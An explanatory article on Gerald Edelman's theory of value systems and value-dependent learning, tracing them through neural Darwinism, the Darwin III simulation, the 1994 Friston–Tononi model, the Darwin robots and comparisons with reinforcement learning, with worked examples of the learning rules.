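# Gerald Edelman's Value Systems and Value-Dependent Learning

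## What Edelman meant by a value system

In the brain theory of the American biologist Gerald Edelman (1929–2014), a value system is a neural structure that responds to events important for the organism and broadcasts a signal over much of the brain. The signal changes how strongly experience modifies synapses, the connections between neurons. In value-dependent learning, the change in a synapse depends on both this signal and the activity of the two neurons that the synapse joins.

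Value systems are one part of a larger theory, neuronal group selection, which Edelman first proposed in 1978 and also called neural Darwinism. He modeled it on immunology, where his work on the structure of antibodies had earned him a share of the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance, and a foreign molecule triggers the multiplication of those cells whose antibodies happen to fit. Immunologists had once supposed that an antibody instead takes its shape by folding around the foreign molecule, which in effect instructs it. In *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi apply the idea of selection to the brain, arguing that experience selects from variety that is already there.

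### Selection among circuits

In *Neural Darwinism* (1993), a review of the theory, Edelman gave two reasons for thinking that brains work this way. First, the fine wiring of individual brains varies far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine. Second, the world a newborn animal meets is not already divided into labeled objects and events. A brain that worked like a computer would need reliable wiring and signals with fixed meanings, and Edelman thought that real brains had neither. He treated the variation in wiring as the raw material for selection.

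The variation arises in development. Genes constrain the broad anatomy, but growing neurons branch, migrate and die partly by chance, so each region ends up with many different local circuits. These circuits, called neuronal groups, each contain hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Experience then strengthens some synapses and weakens others, mostly without altering the anatomy, so the circuits it has strengthened are more likely to respond when similar signals return. For instance, the boundaries in the brain's map of the fingers shift according to how much an animal uses each finger.

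Edelman said that nothing reproduces in this process. Natural selection works by differential reproduction, he explained, whereas selection in the brain works by differential amplification of synapses. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought "neural Edelmanism" was a better name for the theory. Edelman replied that his critics had misunderstood selection. The dispute matters more for the theory's name than for value systems, because the case for value systems requires only a variety of circuits and some process that strengthens them unequally.

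Brain areas coordinate through reentry, Edelman's term for continuous two-way signalling along many parallel connections. Different areas of the visual system respond to colour, shape and movement, and no master area assembles the results. When one object excites groups in two areas at once, signalling between the areas strengthens the links between those groups, and they come to respond together. Edelman sharply distinguished reentry, which has no defined output to correct, from feedback, which corrects one using an error signal that travels round a fixed loop.

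### The criterion that selection needs

Reentry and ordinary synaptic change link whatever occurs together, and the sight of food is as well correlated with a movement that knocks it out of reach as with one that grasps it. To select useful behaviour, the brain also needs something that favours the grasping movement.

Edelman held that animals inherit value. In *The idea of value*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2005, he said that selection within a lifetime "can't occur unless you've already inherited something that we call value". Natural selection among ancestors supplies the standard for selection among neural circuits. In *Neural Darwinism* (2004), a magazine interview, Edelman described value systems as biased toward life because survival had shaped them, but he denied that this made them moral. He said that moral values come later, when people with a common language formulate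 rights for the members of their society.

Edelman's candidates for value systems were about six structures he called diffuse ascending systems. Each is a small group of neurons that releases a neuromodulator, a chemical that alters how other neurons respond and change, over wide areas of the brain. The locus coeruleus, a pair of bluish spots in the brainstem with about 6,000 neurons each by Edelman's count, releases noradrenaline in response to events such as an alarming sound. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain release dopamine when someone works for a reward. Other groups release acetylcholine. In his interview, Edelman describes all of these as sources of reward or punishment, but a sudden noise is not obviously either, so his category is better understood as covering importance in general, with reward as one case.

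In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) describe three properties that suit neuromodulatory systems to this role. These systems respond to cues that mattered in evolution, which provides a criterion for value. Their fibres spread widely, so they can influence circuits throughout the brain without targeting a specific one. The substances they release can modulate changes in synaptic strength, so their effect outlasts the event. The paper also simulates a value system whose inputs can learn.

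The wide spread has a cost. The same signal reaches synapses that contributed to a successful act and synapses that had nothing to do with it, and something local has to separate them. A simple rule with three factors does this:

Δw = η × x × y × v

Here Δw is the change in the strength of a synapse, η (the learning rate) is a small constant, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and v is the value signal. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 0.30, with η = 0.1, x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and v = 1. The change is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04, so the strength rises to 0.34. A neighbouring synapse whose sending neuron is silent receives the same value signal but does not change, because x = 0. If v = 0, neither synapse changes, however active the neurons are.

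Edelman and his colleague George Reeke used a more elaborate rule in practice. Their patent for a learning machine, *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, measures each of the three factors against a threshold. In one version, when value is present, a synapse grows stronger if both neurons are active and weaker if only one is. The rule also allows for delay. An arm movement may be over before its result appears, and by then the neurons that caused it may have fallen silent, which would make the simple product zero. Activity at a synapse therefore produces a simulated "modifying substance" that decays slowly, and the rule uses a time average of the receiving neuron's activity. This way, a late value signal can still act on recently used connections.

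Edelman did not always describe the effect as multiplication. Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes him in 2003 as saying that value systems constrain selection by "modulating or altering synaptic thresholds". A signal that scales every change works differently from one that determines which changes occur at all, so the three-factor product is best understood as the common core of a family of rules.

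### Darwin III

The first concrete case is Darwin III, a computer simulation of an animal fixed to one spot, with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm, among objects that moved at random. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes it as an automaton whose behaviour results from its encounters with its world rather than from programming. The programmers specified its anatomy, including its value networks, and the rules for synaptic change.

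Edelman expressed the inherited value for the eye as "seeing is better than not seeing". When light strongly stimulated the centre of the retina, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had been active shortly before. Detecting this stimulation requires only some cells with suitable connections to the central retina. Nothing in this arrangement specifies which way the eye should turn to bring a light there, but with experience the eye began jumping to objects and following them.

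Reaching is the more instructive example, because an arm with four joints can bring its tip to the same point in many ways. Edelman and Reeke's patent covers an automaton with the same kinds of eye, arm and touch systems, built from 5,747 simulated neurons and 153,252 connections, and explains how value guides the arm:

- Spontaneous activity and sensory input in a simulated motor area produce a variety of gestures, most of them useless at first.
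- Value cells receive two overlapping maps, one of the position of the hand and one of the position of the object. Their firing threshold is high, so they respond most when the two positions nearly coincide.
- Their output goes to the connections that link the sight of the target and the felt posture of the arm to the motor area. Connections that were active during a gesture that brought the hand close grow stronger.
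- When a similar target and posture recur, that gesture is more likely. A further circuit, modelled on the cerebellum, learns to suppress gestures that do not help.

The patent also describes computing value from change. The simulation takes a quantity that depends, for example, on the distance between hand and object, calculates how much it has changed since the previous time step, and smooths the result. Value is then higher when the hand is moving closer to the object and low when it is only resting nearby.

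Before training, the paths of Darwin III's arm fanned out in many directions from the starting point. After training, they converged on the target area. As Edelman had expected, the automata showed no convergent behaviour when the experimenters removed the value networks. That result confirms that learning depended on value in this design, but it is weak evidence about brains, because if a value signal multiplies every synaptic change, removing it is bound to stop the learning. In the 2005 interview, Edelman claimed only that such models showed the theory was self-consistent.

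He also acknowledged that his group might have unintentionally biased Darwin III's behaviour through their choices of networks and stimuli, and that the model's world was too simple for a fair comparison with real animals. Those worries led the group to control physical robots with simulated nervous systems.

### Value, goals and instructions

Value, in Edelman's sense, is a bias on what the brain keeps. When the automaton Darwin III learned to reach, its value signal registered, after the fact, that the hand had come near the object, and the learning rule kept more of whatever had just been active. An instruction would have given the joint angles, or at least the direction and size of the error to correct, but the value signal contained neither. No two versions of the automaton behaved identically, though all tended toward behaviour that their value systems favoured.

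It is harder to say that value is not a goal. Edelman and Reeke write that the value cells respond more when an action has been more successful "in attaining a particular goal", and they suggest lowering value in proportion to the energy a movement uses, so that the machine finds efficient movements. The designers plainly had a goal and wired in a measure of it, but the automaton had no representation of that goal that it could use to plan a movement. Value therefore does differ from a goal, but by less than the contrast between selection and instruction suggests. A designer who specifies the measure in enough detail can determine much of the behaviour, and critics later charged that a separate value system is a hidden controller.

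### Conditioning, reward and prediction

Psychologists use the term "conditioning" for learning from consequences, in which an animal comes to respond to a cue, or to repeat an action, because something that matters to it follows. A dog that hears a bell before each meal begins to salivate at the bell. In second-order conditioning, the experimenter then pairs a light with the bell but never with food, and the dog comes to salivate at the light too.

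Darwin III had only innate value. Its designers fixed what its value networks responded to, and the networks needed no prior experience to respond. Second-order conditioning requires more, because the bell must partly take over food's original role in reinforcing learning. In Edelman's framework, the bell must gain acquired value, which means that changes in the value system's own inputs must make the system respond to this once-neutral cue.

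Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how a program can learn which actions to take from a reward signal. Many of its methods keep a running prediction of future reward and learn from the temporal-difference error, the amount by which each new moment turns out better or worse than predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, V(s) is the prediction made in the previous situation s, r is the reward received on leaving it, and V(s′) is the prediction in the new situation s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ = 1 and a bell raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 before any food arrives, the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The bell alone can therefore drive learning about whatever came before it, which is how such a program reproduces second-order conditioning.

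The word "value" causes confusion because in reinforcement learning it means V, a prediction, while Edelman's value is a signal that modulates synaptic change. In that role, its nearest counterpart is the error δ. The similarity is closer still in the patent's reaching scheme based on change, which passes on the change in a measure of nearness. With no reward and no discounting, the formula for δ likewise reduces to the change in V. However, Edelman and Reeke wired in the measure of nearness, whereas a reinforcement-learning program learns V from experience.

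Karl Friston worked at Edelman's Neurosciences Institute in the early 1990s. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) recalls telling a group meeting about the formal links between value learning and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of decisions. By his account, Edelman did not welcome the comparison. Edelman called the urge to cast theories in mathematics "mathematosis", and he sent Friston to the library for six months to read the great biologists. Friston warns that some of his anecdotes may not be true, but he says the group did publish its 1994 paper on value with all the mathematics in an appendix.

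## The 1994 model: how neutral cues acquire value

Darwin III's value networks responded to the same kinds of event after training as before it. Friston and colleagues wrote their 1994 paper mainly to show how a value system could learn to respond to cues beyond its innate ones. In their simulation, the value system's own inputs are plastic, so experience can change their strength, and the value signal modulates those changes too. Cues that had no effect on the value system at first came to trigger it.

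### How the paper came about

Researchers at Edelman's Neurosciences Institute in New York were already studying value when Karl Friston arrived. In his memoir, Friston writes that he replaced Read Montague, who had been working on theories of value and optimization within neuronal group selection. Montague later published work with Peter Dayan and others linking the firing of dopamine neurons to value learning. Friston remembers Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, later his co-authors on the 1994 paper, as the two key young men at the institute.

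The paper followed the six months of biological reading that Edelman prescribed after Friston brought up dynamic programming. The mathematics was moved to an appendix, but the paper still closes by discussing how value-dependent learning relates to models of reinforcement learning, the comparison that had caused the trouble. Looking back, Friston thinks Edelman was right in one sense, since selectionist thinking already contained the deep questions about optimality. He also thinks Edelman's "puritanical convictions" left other people to connect value with information theory and probability theory. Friston later attempted this with Adams and Montague. Their paper *What is value* (2012) argues that value is the evidence for an agent's internal model of its world.

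### The parts of the model

A later essay on the 1994 model names its parts. According to Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, the simulation included these areas, most of them named after regions of real brains:

| Simulated area | Role in the model |
|---|---|
| Visual area | Responds to what the eye sees |
| Auditory area | Responds to sounds |
| Superior colliculus | Controls eye movements |
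| Lateral hypothalamus | Generates innate value signals |
| Central nucleus of the amygdala | Brings value information together |
| Diffuse value system | Modulates synaptic change |

The visual and auditory areas both connect to the superior colliculus, so sights and sounds can move the eye. Innate value can train these eye movements through the hypothalamus, which excites the amygdala. The amygdala drives the diffuse value system, which modulates changes in the connections to the colliculus.

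Acquired value depends on one more connection, a plastic one from the visual area to the amygdala. Once this connection is strong enough, a visual stimulus can trigger the value signal without input from the hypothalamus.

### Learning to look at a target

The model's first task was to learn foveation, turning the eye so that an image falls on the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Much as in Darwin III, innate value guided this learning by strengthening the connections that produced successful eye movements.

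Friston and colleagues then extended value-dependent change to the inputs of the value system. When innate value excites the amygdala, the visual cells that respond to the target are also active, and the value signal is present. These are the three factors in the basic learning rule, so the connection from those visual cells to the amygdala strengthens. After some repetitions, the target has acquired value, and the sight of it alone can excite the amygdala.

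With this change, the model learned the eye movement better. According to Wu's description of the learning curves, the intact model learned faster and more reliably than a version without the connection from the visual area to the amygdala. By the same account, the cut version still learned because innate value could reach the value system through the hypothalamus.

This comparison is more informative than removing Darwin III's value networks, which was bound to stop the learning. Here both versions could learn, so the comparison could have shown that acquired value added little.

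It is less clear why the intact model learned faster. Acquired value may supply a useful signal at more of the right moments. The visual cells most active when innate value arrives are likely to be those that respond to a target at the centre of view. If these cells gain a connection to the amygdala, centring a target becomes valuable in itself, even on a trial when the innate event comes late. But the intact model may also have learned faster because it produced more value signal overall. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the cut version the same total amount of extra value at random times.

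### Learning about sounds without a reward

In the paper's hardest test, Friston and colleagues taught the model to respond differently to different sounds. They used second-order conditioning, and none of the sounds brought direct positive reinforcement. Wu describes the responses as eye movements.

Telling sounds apart is a stricter test than responding to sound. The value signal spreads widely, so a poorly designed model might become more responsive to every sound. To distinguish between sounds, the model has to strengthen the connections for one sound more than the connections for another.

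A toy calculation makes the logic easier to follow. It is an illustration and does not use the paper's equations. Suppose a light already carries an acquired value of 0.6, and a tone that accompanies it gains one fifth of the total value present. With no reward, one pairing adds this much to the tone's value:

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

If each pairing also brings a penalty of 0.1, the tone still gains:

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.10

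Another tone, which never accompanies the light, gains nothing in the version without a penalty. If it brings the same penalty of 0.1, it loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The difference between the two tones is 0.12 in both versions, so the penalty lowers the value of each tone without making them harder to tell apart.

The full model also learned the discrimination under slight negative reinforcement. The term here evidently means a weak penalty, although psychologists usually use it for the removal of something unpleasant. A test with no reinforcement would leave open the possibility that a small innate reward had crept into the trials and caused the learning. Slight negative reinforcement helps to rule this out because, when the direct reinforcement is negative, the positive influence has to come from acquired value.

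The penalty has to be slight. In the toy calculation, a penalty of 0.6 cancels the tone's gain, and a penalty of 0.8 turns it into a loss of 0.04.

The calculation also holds the light's value fixed, but a light that no longer leads to a reward should gradually lose its value. If the light lost a fifth of its remaining value after each pairing, the tone would gain 0.12, 0.096 and 0.077 in successive pairings without a penalty. With the penalty of 0.1, the tone would start to lose value at the tenth pairing. Second-order learning depends on value left over from earlier rewards, so it cannot continue indefinitely without new ones.

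The simulation shows that a value system with plastic inputs is enough to produce second-order conditioning. Friston and colleagues take their results as further support for applying selectional principles to the brain, but reinforcement-learning programs can produce second-order conditioning without a varied population of circuits to select from. The result is therefore better evidence for the usefulness of acquired value than for neuronal group selection as a whole.

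### Changes in the senses

A neuron's receptive field is the range of stimuli to which it responds, such as sounds near a particular pitch. As the model learned to discriminate, its receptive fields changed, and its units (simulated neurons) responded more strongly to valuable cues in particular. Value therefore changed both how the model registered the sounds and how it acted on them.

A broadcast signal makes such changes easy to explain. If the signal also reaches the synapses through which sounds excite the auditory units, it will strengthen the ones that a valuable sound has just activated. This can speed up later learning, because a stronger sensory response makes the sending neuron more active, which in the three-factor rule produces a larger synaptic change for the same value signal.

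Friston and colleagues also tracked the value system's responses during learning and examined how they transferred from one sense to another. After such a transfer, a sound can trigger the value signal that previously required a visual cue. For the sound to trigger it directly, the auditory area must have its own route to the value system, but Wu describes only the visual route.

The rest of the brain receives the same broadcast whether a light or a tone set it off. A tone that has acquired value can therefore reinforce any behaviour that the light could reinforce, and it can pass value on to further cues.

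### Why this matters for sequences of behaviour

Useful behaviour often takes several steps, and the innate reward comes only at the end. A bird that hears a rustle in the leaves has to turn toward it, spot the insect, approach and peck before it tastes anything. The taste must somehow strengthen the synapses that made the bird turn, even though they have been inactive for several seconds.

Edelman and Reeke's learning rule can bridge a short delay because activity at a synapse leaves a slowly decaying trace, but over a long sequence the trace becomes faint. Suppose, for illustration, that the trace halves every second, and that the taste has a value of 1 and arrives four seconds after the turn. The taste then acts on the synapses that produced the turn with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0625. If the sight of the insect has an acquired value of 0.6 and comes one second after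 the turn, it acts on them with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, almost five times as much.

Learning can therefore work backward from the reward. The sight of the insect gains value because it comes before the taste, and the rustle gains value because it comes before the sight. Each cue can then reinforce the action that leads to it. Eventually the bird follows a series of cues with acquired value until it reaches one with innate value.

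Friston and colleagues presented sequence learning as an important implication of their model, but their second-order test added only one link to the chain of cues. Longer chains are harder to learn because each early cue gets its value from the cue that follows it. If one cue in the middle acquires too much value, the error passes back to every cue before it. Edelman's group later gave a robot, Darwin V, a value system with plastic inputs.

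### When acquired value sustains itself

A value signal that trains its own inputs can also run out of control. Under the plain three-factor rule, a cue with some acquired value triggers the value signal whenever it appears. The signal then strengthens the cue's connection to the value system, whether or not a reward follows, so a cue could gain value just by appearing often. A working model needs to prevent this, for example by letting connections decay or by subtracting the value that the cue already predicts, as temporal-difference learning does.

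Wu built a separate simulation that gives some idea of the drawbacks of acquired value. An artificial creature moves among food and dangerous objects and learns a positive or negative weight for the sight of each. The table shows the average weights with and without the connection from the visual area to the amygdala.

| Version of Wu's simulation | Weight for food | Weight for danger |
|---|---|---|
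| With the connection | 0.603 | −0.341 |
| Without the connection | 0.343 | −0.068 |

The connection increased the weight for danger fivefold and nearly doubled the weight for food. The creature with the connection turned away from danger at a greater distance. It also gave up food near a boundary, because approaching the food risked a collision. The creature without the connection usually reacted only at close range and went after such food more often.

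Wu interprets the difference as the origin of cognition, in which a creature begins to live among feelings it creates. Connection weights are not evidence of feelings, but Wu's more modest claim, that acquired value can outlast the events that produced it, is easier to accept. In Wu's account, the creature's sense of threat falls as it turns away from a dangerous object, and this fall acts as a positive signal that reinforces turning away. A creature that reliably avoids an object rarely touches it, so it has little chance to learn that the object has become harmless.

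## Value systems in four Darwin robots

Edelman's group moved from Darwin III to robots partly because they were concerned that a simulated world can make a task too easy. *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices* (Krichmar and Edelman, 2008) gives the example of an object in a computer-generated scene. The object already has a definite outline, so the simulated eye never has to find one. In a real room, the robot has to separate each object from its background using only a camera image. A real room also has noise and variety that would be laborious to program.

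Edelman called these robots brain-based devices because a simulated nervous system modelled on real anatomy controlled each one. All of them had value systems, but these differed in whether they could learn and whether their signals distinguished good events from bad ones.

### Darwin IV and Darwin V

In 1992, Edelman, Reeke and colleagues described Darwin IV, a robot that tracked a light and sorted coloured blocks. A "snout" measured each block's electrical conductivity, which stood in for taste, and this measurement triggered the value signals that guided the sorting.

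A block's conductivity makes no difference to a robot's survival. In the 2005 interview *Brain based device*, Edelman compared the robots' built-in value systems to the one people inherit from evolution, but said the group could equally well have made the good taste bad. The designers took the place of natural selection, so the robots can show what an innate value system does but not how one comes to favour the right things.

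Sporns, Almássy and Edelman gave the next robot, Darwin V, a value system whose responses changed with conditioning. The 1994 model had already shown this kind of acquired value in simulation, but Darwin V moved around, so its preferences affected its later experience. If the sight of a block came to trigger value and approach, the robot would meet more blocks of that kind.

### Darwin VII learns which blocks to avoid

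Darwin VII had wheels, a camera, two microphones and a gripper that measured conductivity. It moved around a black-walled enclosure containing six-centimetre metal cubes with patterns on top. When the robot came near a cube, the robot's light made the cube emit a tone.

| Pattern | Conductivity | "Taste" | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Strong | Good | 3.9 kHz |
| Blobs | Weak | Bad | 3.3 kHz |

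The robot's simulated nervous system had 19,556 units and about 450,000 connections. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 neurons over 200 milliseconds. According to Edelman's supplement to *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007), the robot could already drive forward, back away from walls, and grip any block that entered its gripper. The designers had also fixed the connections for tracking objects, using results from an earlier study. The robot had to learn whether to take a block or back away from it.

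The group trained seven "subjects". All used the same body and overall anatomy, but each had different random connections and its own history of encounters. At first, they picked up both kinds of block equally often. After ten presentations of each kind, the subjects as a group responded correctly more than 90% of the time. They continued to grip the striped blocks and backed away from the blobbed ones before tasting them.

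Learning about a bad block works like this:

1. The robot grips a block with blobs on it, and the pattern excites certain units in a higher visual area.
2. The bad taste excites a motor area that makes the robot back away. The connection from taste to this area is fixed, so the robot needs no training to respond.
3. The taste also excites the value area, which broadcasts its signal to the visual, auditory and motor areas.
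4. The units that respond to blobs and the units for backing away are active together while the value signal is present, so the connections between them strengthen.
5. Later, the sight of blobs can excite the motor area without the taste. If the activity for backing away exceeds the activity for approach by more than 0.3, the robot backs away.

When a block tastes good, the taste instead excites the motor area for approach, and the connections from the stripe units to that area strengthen. The value area responds to both good and bad tastes, so its signal marks salience, meaning that something important has happened, but not whether it was good or bad. The fixed connections from taste to the motor areas determine whether the robot learns to approach or avoid the block.

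In Darwin VII, a bad taste strengthens the connections to the motor area for backing away, just as a good taste strengthens the connections to the motor area for approach. This does not quite fit Krichmar and Edelman's general description of value, in which positive value makes a behaviour more likely to recur and negative value biases synapses in the opposite direction.

The difference affects how much the robot can discover. Darwin III had to find useful gestures among many random ones, but Darwin VII already had the correct response to each taste and learned to make it sooner. In *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, Edelman calls Darwin VII's learning instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, but in the interview he compared the robots' learning to that of Pavlov's dog. Darwin VII's wiring is closer to Pavlov's case, because a new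 cue comes to trigger an existing reflex.

The visual and auditory areas also had plastic connections to the value area, so a pattern or tone could acquire value. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, lists second-order conditioning among Darwin VII's abilities. Edelman described the procedure in the interview, although he attributed the stripes-and-blobs experiment to Darwin IV. Once the robot preferred stripes to blobs, the group added the tones, and the robot learned to respond to them too. The blobbed blocks would give clearer evidence of second-order conditioning, because a trained robot backs away from them before tasting them. It still tastes striped blocks, so their good taste could teach it about their tone directly.

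Edelman also reports reversal learning, in which the experimenters switched which pattern went with which taste. A robot that always avoided blobs would never find out that they now tasted good, so occasional mistakes may have helped the robot learn the new rule.

### A value signal that arrives late

Darwin VII did not broadcast the raw activity of its value area. The simulation calculated the value signal V with this equation:

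V(d) = 1 + f(d) × [S + V(d − 1) × (d − 1)] / d

Here d counts the 200-millisecond cycles since the value area became active, from 1 to 9, and S is the average activity of that area. The fixed weight f(d) is 0.1 for the first two cycles, rises through 0.3 and 0.7 to 1.0 in the fifth and sixth, and then falls by the same steps to 0.1 in the ninth.

Suppose S stays at 1 throughout. In the sixth cycle, f(6) is 1.0 and the previous value is 2.69, so:

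V(6) = 1 + 1.0 × [1 + 2.69 × 5] / 6 = 3.41

The same calculation for all nine cycles gives a delayed pulse:

| Cycle d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(d) | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 2.69 | 3.41 | 3.15 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

Darwin VII's value signal peaks in the sixth cycle, a little over a second after the value area becomes active. Edelman and Reeke's earlier rule relied on a fading trace at the synapse, but in Darwin VII the signal itself starts slowly and lasts long enough to overlap with the robot's response.

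Under this equation, the pulse also depends little on the strength of the event. If S is 1 in the first cycle and then drops to 0, V still reaches 2.92 in the sixth cycle, because most of each new value comes from the previous one. Even if S is zero throughout, V never falls below 1. V is therefore close to a standard "learn now" pulse, which suits a signal of salience better than a measure of reward.

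The value signal then enters the rule for changing synapses. Edelman prints the rule for Darwin VII as:

Δc = V × [η × y × B(y) − ε × (c − c₀)]

In this equation, c is the strength of a connection, c₀ is its original strength, η is the learning rate, and y is the activity of the receiving unit. B(y) is negative when the receiving unit is weakly active and positive when its activity passes a threshold, which changes with the unit's recent activity. The last part of the equation returns the connection toward its original strength at a rate set by ε.

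The equation for value-dependent synapses omits the activity of the sending unit, although the accompanying text says that the change in strength depends on it. This is probably a misprint, since the supplement includes that activity in its equation for synapses that do not depend on value. Without this term, a bad taste would strengthen the connections from both blob and stripe units to the motor area for backing away, even if the stripe units were silent. The robot could become more inclined to back away, but it could not learn which pattern to avoid.

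### Darwin X finds a hidden platform

Darwin X had a harder problem than Darwin VII, because the place it had to reach looked the same as the rest of the floor. Its task was a dry version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims through cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. A rat with an intact hippocampus, a brain structure needed for remembering places and events, can later use landmarks to swim straight to the platform.

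Darwin X had a simulated hippocampus, and its whole nervous system contained about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections. It explored a 16-by-14-foot enclosure with coloured paper on the walls as landmarks. The platform was a circle of black paper that the robot's camera could not distinguish from the floor, but an infrared sensor detected it at close range.

Value affected only two sets of plastic connections, which ran from the hippocampus to the area that represented possible headings and to the value area itself. Connections within the hippocampus changed with activity alone. The robot therefore didn't need value to learn to recognise places, but it did need value to learn which way to go from them and which places led to the platform.

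For these two sets of connections, the group replaced V with a temporal-difference term, which is closely related to the prediction error used in reinforcement learning. The term compares the value area's current activity, S(t), or a reward signal, with its activity 13 cycles earlier, S(t − τ). R⁺ is the positive signal from the platform, and R⁻ is the negative signal from hitting a wall. The examples below assume an earlier activity of 0.3 and a collision strength of 1.

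| Situation | Temporal-difference term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches the platform | R⁺ − S(t − τ) | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Robot hits a wall | S(t − τ) − R⁻ | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 |
| Neither happens | S(t) − S(t − τ) | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

A positive result generally strengthens the affected connections, and a negative one weakens them. Unlike Darwin VII's value signal, this term distinguishes good events from bad ones. The 0.2 in the last row also shows how the robot can learn before it reaches the platform. If it moves to a place that excites the value area more, the connections for that move can strengthen immediately.

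The rule for collisions still treats value partly as salience. If the earlier activity was 0.9 instead of 0.3, hitting a wall gives a signal of only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, rather than −0.7. Under the usual temporal-difference formula, a collision would give a more negative signal when the robot had been expecting something good. Darwin X's rule instead gives a weaker one, as if high activity in the value area had partly predicted the collision.

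Every 39 cycles, the robot stopped and looked in three directions, 60 degrees apart. It chose one at random, strongly favoring the direction that most excited its heading area. By Edelman's formula, a direction was about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that produced 0.05 less activity.

Nine subjects each completed 16 trials, starting from four different locations. The median search time fell 58%, from 532.1 seconds in the first four trials to 223.5 in the last four. When the experimenters removed the platform, trained robots concentrated their search where it had been. This is good evidence that they had learned the location, since a robot that had only become faster at exploring would not have concentrated its search there.

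### What the robots can show about brains

The robots show that value-dependent learning can work with a noisy camera, a moving body and an order of events that the programmers did not choose. This is an advance on Darwin III, although much of the robots' behaviour was still built in. Darwin X's routine for stopping, looking around and choosing a direction, for example, was a written algorithm in the ordinary sense. Edelman said in his interview that "we never cheat" by controlling the devices with written algorithms, a claim that is more defensible if it refers only to what the robots learned.

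It is harder to tell how much the value systems contributed. In his 2007 account of Darwin VII and Darwin X, Edelman reports no run with the value system removed. Removing it might not have shown much anyway, for the same reason as in Darwin III.

A better control for Darwin VII would hold V at 1 and change nothing else. The fixed connections from taste already activate the correct motor area while the robot can see the block, so ordinary strengthening of connections between active units might be enough to link the pattern to the response. If the robot learned just as well, its broadcast value signal would be unnecessary for this task. For Darwin X, the experimenters could cut only the connections from the hippocampus to the value area. The platform would still trigger value, but the places leading to it could not acquire any. Comparing this robot with the intact one would measure how much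 acquired value helps with a long route.

The robots' individual differences fit Edelman's theory of selection but do not distinguish it from other theories. Krichmar reports that different Darwin VII subjects learned to categorise objects similarly through very different changes in their synapses. In Darwin X, the group traced activity backward from single units and found many different paths that could make the same unit fire. Edelman called this property degeneracy and suggested that it might be common in living brains. But many artificial neural networks that start with random connections, including networks not based on neuronal group selection, also reach similar behaviour with different connection strengths.

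Darwin X's simulated hippocampus matches biology more closely. Some of its units responded when the robot was in a particular place, as "place cells" do in rats, although the designers had not assigned places to them. The group's analysis also stressed a direct pathway into the hippocampus, and Krichmar and Edelman note that researchers had identified the same functional pathway in rodents. The rodent work appeared in 2002, three years before the Darwin X results, so the agreement is encouraging but does not confirm a prediction made in advance. The Neurosciences Institute says that studies of living animals confirmed predictions from its models, but it gives no examples. Agreement about the hippocampus supports the model of the hippocampus more than the model of value.

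### Value in the plan for a conscious artifact

Edelman hoped this line of work would eventually lead to a conscious machine, which in 2007 he called "a far-off goal" of the design of brain-based devices. At a meeting in 2006, he had already outlined a list of steps toward one, which Jeffrey Krichmar, then a research fellow at the institute, recorded in a notebook. Krichmar published the list in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (2021), warning that his memory of the discussion might be imperfect.

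Value systems are the third of ten steps, listed roughly in order of construction. They follow reentrant architecture and a model of the thalamus and cortex, and precede the design of the body, motor control, general learning and memory, communication, thought, language and a "kindergarten" in which the machine would learn from a teacher. By Krichmar's account, Edelman's theory attributed conscious thought to reentrant signalling between the thalamus and cortex. Value played a more modest role, letting the machine change its behaviour according to what mattered to it.

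The institute had made some progress on the first four steps by 2006, but in 2021 Krichmar judged that nobody had adequately addressed any of the ten, including value. Edelman had told the meeting that value could signal hunger, fear and reward, among other things. Hunger would make the same block worth more at some times than at others, but Darwin VII and Darwin X had no equivalent of it. Krichmar made value systems the focus of his research when he left the institute in 2008, and he was still working on them when he published the roadmap.

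## Value signals, reward in AI and a robot that was misled

Darwin VII's value signal was close to a standard pulse that switched learning on, whereas Darwin X's signal depended on how the present compared with the recent past. This difference can determine whether learning about a cue ever stops.

### Adding value or subtracting a prediction

Suppose a tone always comes before a reward of 1, the tone's acquired value w starts at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2. In one design, the value signal multiplies plasticity and the tone's own value adds to the signal, so each pairing raises w by 0.2 × (1 + w). In another, the signal carries a prediction error, which is the reward minus w, so each pairing raises w by 0.2 × (1 − w). Both rules are simplified illustrations, and neither comes from the 1994 paper.

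| Pairings | Tone's value if it adds to the signal | Tone's value if the prediction is subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5.19 | 0.89 |

With addition, each pairing adds more to w than the one before, and the tone's value soon reaches several times that of the reward it predicts. With subtraction, the gains shrink and w settles at the value of the reward, which is 1 here and would be 0.5 for a reward of 0.5. A designer can stop the growth under addition by capping w, but then the final value depends on the cap rather than the reward.

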